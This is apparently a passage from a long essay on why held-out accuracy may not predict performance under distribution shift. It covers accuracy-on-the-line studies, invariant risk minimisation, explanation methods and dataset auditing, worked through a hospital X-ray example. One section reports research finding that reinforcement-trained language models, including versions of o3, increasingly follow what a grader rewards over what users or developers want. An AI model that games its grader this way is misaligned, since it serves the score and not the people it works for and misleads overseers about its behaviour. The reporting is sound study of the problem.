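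*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gave evidence for the opposite view. It compared a wide range of models on familiar and new data and found that accuracy on one was strongly correlated with accuracy on the other. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife camera photographs, and an artificial task of judging an object's pose.

The models lie close to a straight line after researchers replace each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. If the value on new data is always half the value on familiar data, a model with 84 percent accuracy on familiar data gets 69 percent on new data, and a model with 98 percent gets 84. Both lose accuracy but keep their order. The line is therefore a reason to choose the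 model with the best held-out score, but not to expect that score in use. Measuring the line's slope requires labelled data from the new setting, which could be used to test the model directly.

These two sets of results are compatible, and the table above shows both patterns. The classifier with the better usual score is far better on everything else. The copies in each column differ by only about a tenth of a point on the usual test, so even an exact line would predict almost no difference between them elsewhere, and the differences that do appear are departures from the line. The held-out score can therefore help a developer choose between an old system and a much better new one, but it helps very little when the two systems score about the same, which is the choice developers often face.

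### When the relation reverses

A reversed relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data threatens the testing view more than a weak one, because choosing the best model on familiar data then means choosing a worse one for use. *Accuracy on the Line* did not rule this out. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022), where ID and OOD stand for in-distribution (familiar) and out-of-distribution (new), found reversals in practice, including on tissue slides from several hospitals. It argued that earlier studies could have missed them by examining too narrow a range of models. A researcher who always keeps only the version that scores best on familiar data will not see versions that score worse there but better on new data.

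*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) works out conditions that are sufficient to break the line, for a classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The new setting changes only nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the right answer. Let *ŵᵢ* be the weight that the classifier gives to nuisance feature *i*, and *νᵢ* the average change in that feature. There are three conditions:

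- Each nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least τ in size, and none has a weight above some maximum *M*.
- The changes mostly run against the weights, so that Σ*ŵᵢνᵢ* ≤ −γΣ|*ŵᵢ*| for some positive γ.
- The classifier's margin is small, meaning that its totals are close to the threshold.

If the classifier uses *m* nuisance features, the first two conditions together imply that the average total falls by at least γτ*m*. Because the margin is small, a modest fall is enough to turn right answers into wrong ones, and the fall grows with the number of nuisance features. Noise in the training data makes a classifier more likely to use them, because fitting wrongly labelled examples requires some feature that sets them apart, and an irrelevant one will do.

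The argument covers one simple type of model and shows that the line can break, not that it often does. It depends mostly on the second condition, because changes with no consistent direction would largely cancel out.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts at all

Many researchers took accuracy on the line, the strong linear correlation between models' accuracy on the original and shifted data, as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose instead that most benchmarks do not change the spurious correlations enough to hurt the models that use them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that the linear pattern disappears when those conditions hold.

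The X-ray rules show how a benchmark can miss a shortcut. Suppose each model in a family follows the marker for a random share *m* of patients and the opacity for the rest. Accuracy at the training hospitals is then 0.90 + 0.05*m*, so relying on the marker more often raises the score. At a new hospital where the marker agrees with the diagnosis in a share *r* of cases, accuracy is 0.90 + (*r* − 0.90)*m*. If *r* is 0.92, accuracy at the new hospital rises linearly with accuracy at the training hospitals. If *r* is 0.50, each point gained at the training hospitals comes with a loss of eight points at the new one. The relation reverses only when *r* falls below 0.90, where the marker becomes a worse guide than the opacity. A benchmark built from the hospital where *r* is 0.92 would therefore make the marker look harmless, even though its scans come from outside the training hospitals.

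The team checked the datasets in two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show the line. They suggest that better tests could use data from natural interventions such as a pandemic, which change many links at once. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also found the problem in a collection of about two million comments from news sites. The team recommends preferring benchmarks without the line and being wary of averages.

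This advice makes sense for comparing methods for resisting shortcuts. It is less helpful for estimating how often shortcuts do harm, because a benchmark chosen for showing reversals will show them. If a system will be used in conditions like those in the benchmarks that show the line, held-out scores may be a good guide to which model is best.

### Reversals hidden inside an average

A second paper from 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, returned to data on which the line does appear. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which test cases from the new setting each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for the group of these cases, of a given size, on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data. To guard against chance, they chose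 the group using some models and measured the correlation on others.

The table gives the largest group they report for each task with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Task | Models | New test cases | Largest group with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding in a chest X-ray | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Objects, tested on sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| Objects, tested on another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
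| Animals, tested at another camera site | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Tumours in tissue, another new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Toxic comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between models' performance at the familiar hospitals and their performance on the new scans was +0.86 over all the new scans and −0.60 over the selected 55,000, which were three quarters of the total. Models that did better at the familiar hospitals therefore tended to do worse on the selected scans, but they must have done enough better on the remaining quarter to make the overall correlation strongly positive.

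The correlation stayed positive in random groups of cases. It was near zero among the cases that models most often got wrong, so the method is not just collecting hard cases. The team also selected the new cases furthest from the familiar ones, using distances computed with a large image model. These groups often had positive correlations too, and selecting by distance consistently missed the reversals. This counts against the similarity view, because the troublesome cases were not the ones that looked most unfamiliar.

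The result has several limits. A correlation of −0.60 shows the direction and tightness of the relation, but not how much accuracy the better models lost. The researchers also selected the groups because the relation reversed in them, and no hospital treats only the patients in such a group. A reversal can also have causes other than a spurious feature. If two hospitals label borderline scans differently, a model that learns the first hospital's labelling practice more exactly will agree less with the second's labels. The selected X-rays did differ from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in some medical conditions, but most of the tasks had no such information to check. The researchers are suitably careful in the published abstract, where they claim only that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging.

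Models trained on both images and text, which Salaudeen and colleagues used without further training on these tasks, did not show the reversal, and their correlations on the selected cases ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The team does not count this as evidence of robustness, because either both sets of cases were unfamiliar to these models in the intended sense or both were familiar, since the data are public and may have been in their training.

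### Where the dispute stands

Results from 2026 have not restored the line as a general rule. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines provenance shift, in which the link between the source of the data and the right answer changes, as when one hospital's patients are sicker than another's. Over five training runs with different random seeds, accuracy on the group a model served worst in familiar data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy in shifted data. The size of the shift predicted accuracy on the shifted data much better. Five runs are few, and worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure than the average accuracy that produced the original line. But the finding fits the marker example, where knowing how much the link has changed is more useful than knowing the old score.

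Some methods estimate accuracy in the new setting without labels, for instance from how confident a model is or how often several models agree. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that most do well when researchers damage the pictures artificially but generally fail on natural shifts. Testing on other existing datasets is not always reliable either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares such tests with known failures of question-answering models and challenges the assumption that the tests capture the failures that matter in use. Boglioni and colleagues, as the first section described, found that success on one shifted dataset did not reliably predict success on another.

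The line is best seen as a common pattern among models of widely differing quality, on shifts that leave the useful links mostly intact. Nobody can tell from familiar data alone whether the next shift will be of that kind. So the held-out score is reasonable evidence for preferring a much better model to a much worse one, but poor evidence that either will be reliable in a new setting.

### Which part of the guarantee fails

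Suppose the developer tested the marker rule on 10,000 scans from the training hospitals and measured 95 percent accuracy. By Hoeffding's bound, the rule's accuracy at those hospitals is within 2 points of that figure. The mistake is to extend this result to patients at the new hospital, because the bound assumes that all patients are drawn from the same distribution, and these patients are not.

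The bound can be extended to allow for a difference between the test distribution and the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. "The rule is right" is an event, so the rule's accuracy cannot differ by more than δ between the two settings. With a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−2*nt*²), the accuracy in use is therefore within *t* + δ of the test score. More test scans reduce *t* but not δ.

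In the X-ray example, only the marker's link to the diagnosis changes, from 95 percent agreement to 50, so δ is 0.45. The guaranteed accuracy at the new hospital is then 0.95 − 0.02 − 0.45 = 0.48 for the marker rule and 0.43 for the opacity rule. Both guarantees are correct, but they wrongly rank the marker rule higher, because δ measures how much the setting has changed and not whether a given rule depends on what changed. Calculating δ also required describing the scans in terms of marker and opacity, and, as Corfield argued, whether a distribution has shifted depends on which features one records.

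A better remedy is to sample hospitals as well as scans. Hoeffding's inequality also covers averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so each hospital's accuracy can count as one observation, and *n* becomes the number of hospitals. With five hospitals, the bound on the probability that the measured average is off by more than 20 points is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, however many scans each hospital supplies. With a hundred hospitals, the bound falls below 0.1 percent. For a margin of 10 points, the same bound would take about 380 hospitals. The result is an average over hospitals, so the model could still do badly at a few.

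The developer would have to draw those hospitals at random from all that will use the system, rather than rely on volunteers. Even then, the sample cannot include a scanner that a hospital buys next year. To trust the test after that purchase, the developer has to judge that the new scanner does not change whatever the rule depends on. A developer who never noticed the marker cannot judge this, unless data from several hospitals can reveal which relationships stay the same across them.

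## The view that stable features reveal themselves across environments

Defenders of the causal view think that data from several hospitals can reveal which features are stable. The scanner marker predicts pneumonia only because of how staff at certain hospitals assign patients to scanners, so that link should vary in strength between hospitals. The link between pneumonia and lung opacity depends on how the disease works, which is much the same everywhere. A developer could therefore keep each hospital's data separate, look for features whose relation to the diagnosis does not change, and discard the rest, without naming any feature beforehand.

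Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this view with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose that 80 percent of the cows in pictures from one country stand on green pasture, and 90 percent in pictures from another. Pooling the pictures shows a strong link between grass and cows but hides how the link varies between countries. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of shuffling data before dividing it into training and test sets, because shuffling destroys the information about what varies between sources.

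### Invariant causal prediction

The statistical method behind this idea comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It relies on a property of direct causes. If something changes in the world other than the outcome *Y* itself, the distribution of *Y* given all its direct causes stays the same. In the simplest version, every environment *e* satisfies

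*Yᵉ* = μ + *Xᵉ*γ + εᵉ

Here *X* is the list of measured variables, μ is a constant, and γ holds their weights, which are zero for all but the direct causes. The noise ε is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The variables in *X* may change in any way.

The method has three steps:

1. List every possible subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether its relation to *Y* is the same in all environments, and reject the subset if it is not.
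3. Keep only the variables that appear in every subset that survived.

The third step is very cautious, but it provides a guarantee. The true set of causes is one of the subsets, and a test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. When the test does not reject it, every variable the method keeps must belong to it. So with a probability of at least 95 percent, the method selects only direct causes. It may also select no variables, which is the expected result with a single environment, because the empty subset can't be rejected without a second environment for comparison. The guarantee does not require knowing what changed between the environments, as long as the change did not act directly on *Y*.

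Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the altered strains as the other, and held back the deletions they needed to check the results. The method produced eight checkable predictions that one gene affects another, and six were correct. Random guesses would be correct 9.2 percent of the time, and four other methods produced one or two correct predictions out of eight. With a looser standard for how well a model had to fit, the method produced 21 predictions, of which nine were correct.

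The check covered only eight gene pairs, but it was unusually good because deleting a gene shows directly whether it affects another. Most users have no such experiment. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) pointed out that causal discovery is hard to validate with the data at hand, which leaves the analyst unsure whether to trust the output.

Invariant causal prediction can pick out the relevant features only from a set of named variables that someone has already supplied. Genes can serve as those variables, but a scan provides only pixels, and no single pixel causes or indicates pneumonia. The method also tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable added.

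### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to remove that requirement by having a network learn its own features. They divide the network into a representation Φ, which turns an input into a set of numbers, and a classifier *w*, which turns those numbers into an answer. Training looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. If *Rᵉ* is the average error in environment *e*, the objective is to

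minimise Σₑ *Rᵉ*(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* minimising *Rᵉ*(*w̄* ∘ Φ) over all classifiers *w̄*, for every *e*

The constraint rules out a representation that includes the grass, because the best weight for grass differs between the two countries. The sum rules out useless representations, such as one that gives every picture the same number.

This is hard to solve, since each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at *w* = 1 and adds a penalty:

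minimise Σₑ [*Rᵉ*(Φ) + λ · (d*Rᵉ*(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²]

The derivative measures how much scaling all the network's outputs slightly up or down would change the error in an environment. It is zero when a different scale would not reduce that error. The number λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy.

To test this, the team coloured pictures of handwritten digits red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape could predict the label only 75 percent of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80 percent of cases in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. In the test environment it agreed in only 10 percent. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with the theoretical best in the last row:

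| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The network came close to the result for grey pictures, although the researchers had not specified that colour was the problem. Its training did require a label for each picture's environment, and the researchers had built the two environments so that colour was what varied between them.

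### The X-ray classifier with two training hospitals

Suppose the X-ray developer has two training hospitals. The marker agrees with the diagnosis in 97 percent of cases at the first and 93 percent at the second, opacity agrees in 90 percent at both, and half the patients at each have pneumonia. As before, the two features err independently. The table shows the share of patients with pneumonia in several groups:

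| Patients | First hospital | Second hospital | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| With opacity | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| With the marker | 97% | 93% | No |
| With opacity but no marker | 22% | 40% | No |

Any rule that uses the marker fails the test, whether or not it also uses opacity. The most accurate stable rule is to follow the opacity, which is what the developer would want. (The strict three-step method would not go this far. The empty subset also passes, so no variable appears in every surviving subset and the method names nothing.)

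If the marker agrees in 95 percent of cases at both hospitals, every row of the table is stable. The most accurate stable rule then follows the marker. At a new hospital where the marker is uninformative, that rule is right half the time. Both versions of the example use the same marker and differ only in the pair of hospitals.

Sample size also matters. With 100 scans from each hospital, the gap between 97 and 93 percent is about 1.3 standard errors, too small for a test to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 scans from each, it is about four standard errors. A feature may therefore pass only because the sample was too small to detect a difference.

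The practical penalty adds another difficulty. With +1 for ill or present, −1 for healthy or absent, and squared error as the measure, the best single weight for the marker across both hospitals is 0.90, although the best weight is 0.94 for the first alone and 0.86 for the second. A weight of 0.90 gives a total error of 0.38 and a total penalty of about 0.0104. Opacity alone has a total error of 0.72 and no penalty, so it scores better than the marker only if λ, the penalty's multiplier, is above about 33. Nothing in the training data shows that λ should be that high.

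Some mixtures of the opacity and the marker incur no penalty at either hospital. One such score, 0.625 times the opacity plus about 0.33 times the marker, has a total error of only 0.40, so IRMv1 ranks it above opacity alone at any λ. Its yes-or-no answers still match the opacity, but a patient with opacity scores 0.96 with the marker and 0.29 without it, a difference that means nothing at the new hospital. Adding hospitals that differ only in the marker would not help, because the penalty on this score is zero whatever the marker's rate of agreement. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that a linear penalty might fail to exclude some unstable predictors.

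### Whether choosing environments is a judgment of relevance

Someone has to decide what counts as an environment, and a poor choice can make the method useless or harmful. Dividing one hospital's scans at random produces two sets with the same distribution, so every relation looks stable. Dividing them by something that depends on the diagnosis is worse. Suppose 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of the others later receive antibiotics, and the developer treats the two groups, treated and untreated, as environments. Among patients with opacity, 99 percent of the treated and 50 percent of the untreated have pneumonia, so the relation looks unstable and the method rejects opacity.

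Peters and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the variable used to split the data not be an effect of the outcome. In an analysis of 4,739 American school pupils, they asked what causes someone to complete a college degree, and split the pupils by how far they lived from the nearest four-year college. That distance was settled before the degree, so the degree could not have caused it. Checking the requirement in this way takes causal knowledge that did not come from the data.

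The X-ray case has a related problem, because opacity is an effect of pneumonia and not a cause of it. Opacity passed the test above only because half the patients at each hospital were ill. If 20 percent were ill at the second hospital, 69 percent of patients with opacity there would have pneumonia, compared with 90 percent at the first, and the method would reject opacity even though the disease affects lungs in the same way at both. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss how tasks differ in this respect. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, and the relation between the two tends to be stable. When the label is a biopsy result for a patient whose X-ray is the input, the relation may change. A developer could reweight the scans so that ill patients make up the same share at each hospital, but that means deciding that differences in how common the disease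 is should not count.

A feature can also stay relevant when its relation to the answer changes. A method that treated 2020 and 2022 as two environments would discard dry cough as a sign of COVID-19, although a doctor in either year would have been right to ask about it.

Choosing environments involves a judgment of relevance, but a much less detailed one than a list of features. The developer has to judge that hospitals differ in ways that should not affect the diagnosis. That single judgment covers scanners, markers, compression and anything else nobody has thought of, provided the training hospitals differ in those respects. Doctors can make this judgment with some confidence, and the medical cases described earlier suggest that such broad suspicions are often right. The judgment is still an inductive assumption, as Spelda and Stritecky argued of all such methods.

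### How many environments the method needs

Even well-chosen environments may be too few. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label and *k* others change between environments. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, the objective recovers the ideal rule only if there are more than *k* environments. Otherwise, its best solution uses the changing features and has lower training error than the ideal rule.

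Several unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose scans carry two kinds of marker. The first agrees with the diagnosis in 97 percent of cases at one hospital and 93 percent at another, and the second agrees in 93 percent at the first hospital and 97 percent at the other. Each marker is unstable, but the number of markers on a scan has the same relationship to the diagnosis at both hospitals: 99.8 percent of patients with two markers have pneumonia, as do half of those with one and 0.2 percent of those with none. A rule that counts markers, and guesses at random when there is one, is right 95 percent of the time at both. Data from a third hospital, where each marker agreed in 80 percent of cases, would show that the count is unstable too, because only 94 percent of patients with two markers would be ill there. Medical images probably contain far more than two such features,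 so detecting these combinations may take data from hundreds of hospitals, which few developers have.

Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the problem. They thought this requirement was pessimistic, because two environments had often been enough in their experiments. They had no equivalent theorem for non-linear models, which include modern neural networks.

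Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for the non-linear case is more damaging. They construct a rule that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features everywhere else. It differs from the ideal rule on a share of the training data that shrinks exponentially as the number of changing features grows, so its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a rule learned by ordinary training on nearly every input. If the links between the changing features and the label reverse there, it can be wrong almost every time. This rule is a version of the grue-like classifier from the sceptical argument.

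The theorem proves that such a rule exists and satisfies the objective, but not that training finds it, and a network might well learn something simpler. Still, the method was supposed to provide assurance about unfamiliar environments, and the theorem shows that a low penalty alone cannot. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, ordinary training should do about as well as this method.

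### Comparison with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for learning from several environments, but had tested them inconsistently. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets and nine methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, holding out one environment at a time and giving each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Ordinary training on the pooled data, when done carefully, matched or beat the best methods on every dataset. Both researchers had worked on invariant risk minimisation, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

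They also compared ordinary training with the best published results on four of the collections, and ordinary training scored 0.8 to 2 points higher on each. This comparison is weaker evidence, because most earlier work on two of the collections used smaller networks.

The testbed was not an ideal test of the causal view, because it may have contained few unstable links for an invariance method to remove. In every collection except the coloured digits, the environments differ in how the pictures look, such as photographs versus sketches, but probably not in how the pictures relate to their labels. Salaudeen and colleagues found in 2025 that most such benchmarks do not penalise shortcuts, which supports this reading. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that these methods did not help with changes of style, but weaker evidence about cases like the marker.

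Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that, in both cases, choosing any method's settings, such as λ, requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. They describe three ways to choose, which the X-ray example with agreement rates of 97 and 93 percent can illustrate. The first is to test on held-out scans from both training hospitals, where the marker is more accurate than opacity, by 95 percent to 90. The second is to leave out one hospital at a time and test on it. The marker again leads by 95 to 90, because it is more accurate at both hospitals. The third is to test at the new hospital, where opacity would be more accurate, but this requires labelled data from there, and a developer with those data could have tested the finished system on them. A developer who prefers opacity therefore has to accept lower accuracy at every hospital seen so far.

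Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, helped explain why results with these methods vary so much. They proved that a small network under ordinary training learns both stable and unstable features, and learns the unstable ones faster if their link to the label is stronger. Adding the IRMv1 penalty produces no new features and only selects among those already present, so its success depends on the ordinary training before it. Their remedy repeatedly separates the examples the network gets right from those it gets wrong, and trains it to find new features in the second group while keeping the old ones. This improved the results of several invariance methods on coloured digits and on six more realistic datasets. They also cite findings that retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on a little unbiased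 data works very well. In those cases the network had already learned the relevant feature but lacked information about which features to use.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) has since extended invariant risk minimisation to data without labels. The most encouraging recent evidence for the general idea may be the JPEG experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, in which using one known difference between pictures also made the encoders depend less on other differences that nobody had specified.

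### Strategies that are stable and unwanted

The causal view assumes that the features that stay the same across environments are the ones people want the system to use. This assumption can fail when the labels come from the same source in every environment. The problem has become important in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

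Suppose a language model trains on thousands of kinds of task. A test for stability across them would reject a trick that works on only one kind, such as exploiting a fault in a particular coding exercise. But it would keep the strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. This strategy succeeds in every training environment because the grader's score defines the "right answer".

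Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for how training pressures make some of a model's traits more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a million attempts are spread over a thousand kinds of task, a trick specific to one kind gets about a thousand chances to earn reward, while a general strategy can gain from all million. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning needs more variety to dominate if it is rarer at the start, but always dominates given enough variety. If this is right, variety would remove narrow shortcuts and strengthen reward seeking, which is a general one.

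In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then measured which it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. This is evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run, but it does not show that the variety of the tasks caused the increase.

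The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This suggests that the outcome depends on the model or its training, though a single attempt on a different model does not overturn the original finding.

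Højmark and colleagues could detect the tendency only by creating a situation in which pleasing the grader and serving the user required different behavior. Ordinary training had not created such a situation, however many kinds of task it included, and the researchers had to suspect this particular strategy before they could design the test.

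## The view that inspection can show which features a system uses

Defenders of the inspection view propose examining the trained system, or the data it learned from, to find out which features it uses, and then judging whether those features are acceptable. They want to find unwanted strategies without having to suspect each one beforehand. People would still need a list of features, but the inspection would provide it, and it would have to cover only the features that one system uses.

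### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One argument for inspection is that a high share of right answers is not enough to justify trust. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a system deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Someone who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Similarly, if a court knew only that one company runs 80 percent of a city's buses, it would usually be right to blame that company for every bus crash, but it should not punish the company without looking for a witness.

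Vandenburgh thinks a learned system can resemble the bus statistic. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that always outputs "healthy" is right 98 percent of the time, even though its outputs don't depend on any patient's condition.

Many philosophers hold that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. The belief must be true in every nearby possible situation in which the person would still hold it. A belief based on the stopped clock is not safe, because the clock would also have shown 8:14 a minute later. The marker rule from the X-ray example fails for the same reason. Even if it correctly reports pneumonia in a patient whose scan carries the marker, the same scanner could easily have imaged a healthy patient, and the rule would have given the same answer. DeGrave and colleagues tested their COVID-19 systems in a similar way by pairing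 healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients' scans, and the systems did worse.

Deciding which situations are nearby is as hard as deciding which inputs are similar. Vandenburgh points out that moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but barely changes the situation. One suggestion in the paper is that a situation counts as nearby if it is probable enough given the system's output. But at the training hospitals, a patient is healthy in 5 percent of the cases where the marker rule reports pneumonia, and in 10 percent of the cases where the opacity rule does. With a threshold of 7 percent, only the marker rule would give knowledge. To get the intended result, we have to imagine a healthy patient with the same marker, which means we have already classed the marker as background.

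### Instruments and experts

People also trust instruments and experts without looking inside them, and Durán compared trust in software to trust in a microscope. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that neither the comparison to instruments nor the comparison to experts justifies trust in deep networks.

Some instruments work because a physical process connects them to what they measure. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Astronomers relied on telescopes before anyone understood lenses, because they had found the conditions under which a lens worked and the physics didn't change. A computer simulation lacks this physical connection, but scientists know the principles behind its calculations and when those principles apply. A trained network lacks the connection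 too, and although its developers can read every number in it, they usually can't say what principles it follows.

A physicist may rely on a mathematician's reputation in accepting a theorem, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Nobody has been able to check a network's reasons for its answers in this way, if it has any. Duede does not think a good test record makes up for this, partly because of underspecification and partly because unusual cases can be too varied for any test set to contain them all.

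Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out. He regards inspection methods as a promising start. Opacity matters much less when a random sample from the setting of use is available, because Hoeffding's inequality applies even to rules that people cannot interpret. It matters when the setting changes, because people then need to know what the rule depends on.

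### Explaining a single answer

The most common way to inspect a classifier is to ask which parts of one input led to its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained the husky classifier, introduced a method for this called LIME. For an image, it has five steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
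3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the answer in question.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch, counting copies more if they are closer to the original.
5. Highlight the patches with the largest weights.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any model. Other methods use the network's internal calculations to estimate how much each pixel affects the score.

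Different methods can give different explanations of the same answer. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if a scan shows opacity or a marker, and one scan has both. The score is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The table gives the importance of each feature by four reasonable measures. In the last row, copies of the scan with one feature hidden have half the weight of the original, and copies with both hidden have a tenth of its weight.

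| Measure | Opacity | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when only this feature is hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in score when only this feature is shown | 1 | 1 |
| LIME weight, all copies counted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME weight, closer copies counted more | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These figures are all calculated correctly. But an inspector who hid one feature at a time would conclude that the classifier ignores both features, and even a single method gives different weights depending on how it counts the copies.

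There is also evidence that some methods do not do what they are meant to do. Duede cites work by Ghorbani and colleagues showing that explanations of this kind are fragile, and work by Adebayo and colleagues questioning whether they are suitable for finding faults in a model. A developer could also fool LIME on purpose. The grey-patched scans that LIME uses do not occur in a hospital, so the developer could build a classifier that relies on the marker in ordinary scans and on the opacity in patched ones. LIME would then highlight the opacity.

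The best reply is to treat an explanation as a hint and test it on realistic inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by removing the archive's tag from horse pictures and pasting it onto a car. Vandenburgh likewise recommends using explanations to search for nearby cases that the system gets wrong.

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of them matters. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the network is using opacity or the scanner's noise there. In the photoacoustic study, a network could identify the machine almost perfectly from a patch three millimetres square, so a map centred on the calf would not rule out that shortcut.

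### Comparing many explanations

Reading heat maps one by one is slow, and an inspector may never open the revealing one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search. They computed a heat map for every picture in a class, shrank the maps to a common size and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group. Horse pictures in which the classifier relied on the tag form their own group because their maps highlight the same part of the picture.

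This finds a strategy that nobody suspected if the strategy is common and appears in a consistent place. A shortcut may not form a visible group if it affects one picture in ten thousand or depends on faint noise across the whole image.

### Auditing the data before training

Inspection can also start with the data. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. According to *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), the tool measures two things for each attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph.

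Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the right answer. For an attribute *A* and label *Y*, it is the mutual information

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*A*)

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and H(*Y*|*A*) is what remains once *A* is known, with an adjustment for chance. Detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the input itself. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both, since a model can't exploit what it can't detect.

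An attribute's detectability is harder to measure when the disease also affects the image. A network that used only opacity could predict the marker fairly well, because both are correlated with pneumonia. The tool therefore trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients, so that neither can predict the attribute from whether the patient is ill.

The team applied this to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, leaving out those with missing attributes. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones:

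| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three features are unrelated to skin. Drenkow and colleagues think they indicate which camera or clinic each picture came from. The networks could detect a picture's original height and width even though the team had resized every picture to the same dimensions.

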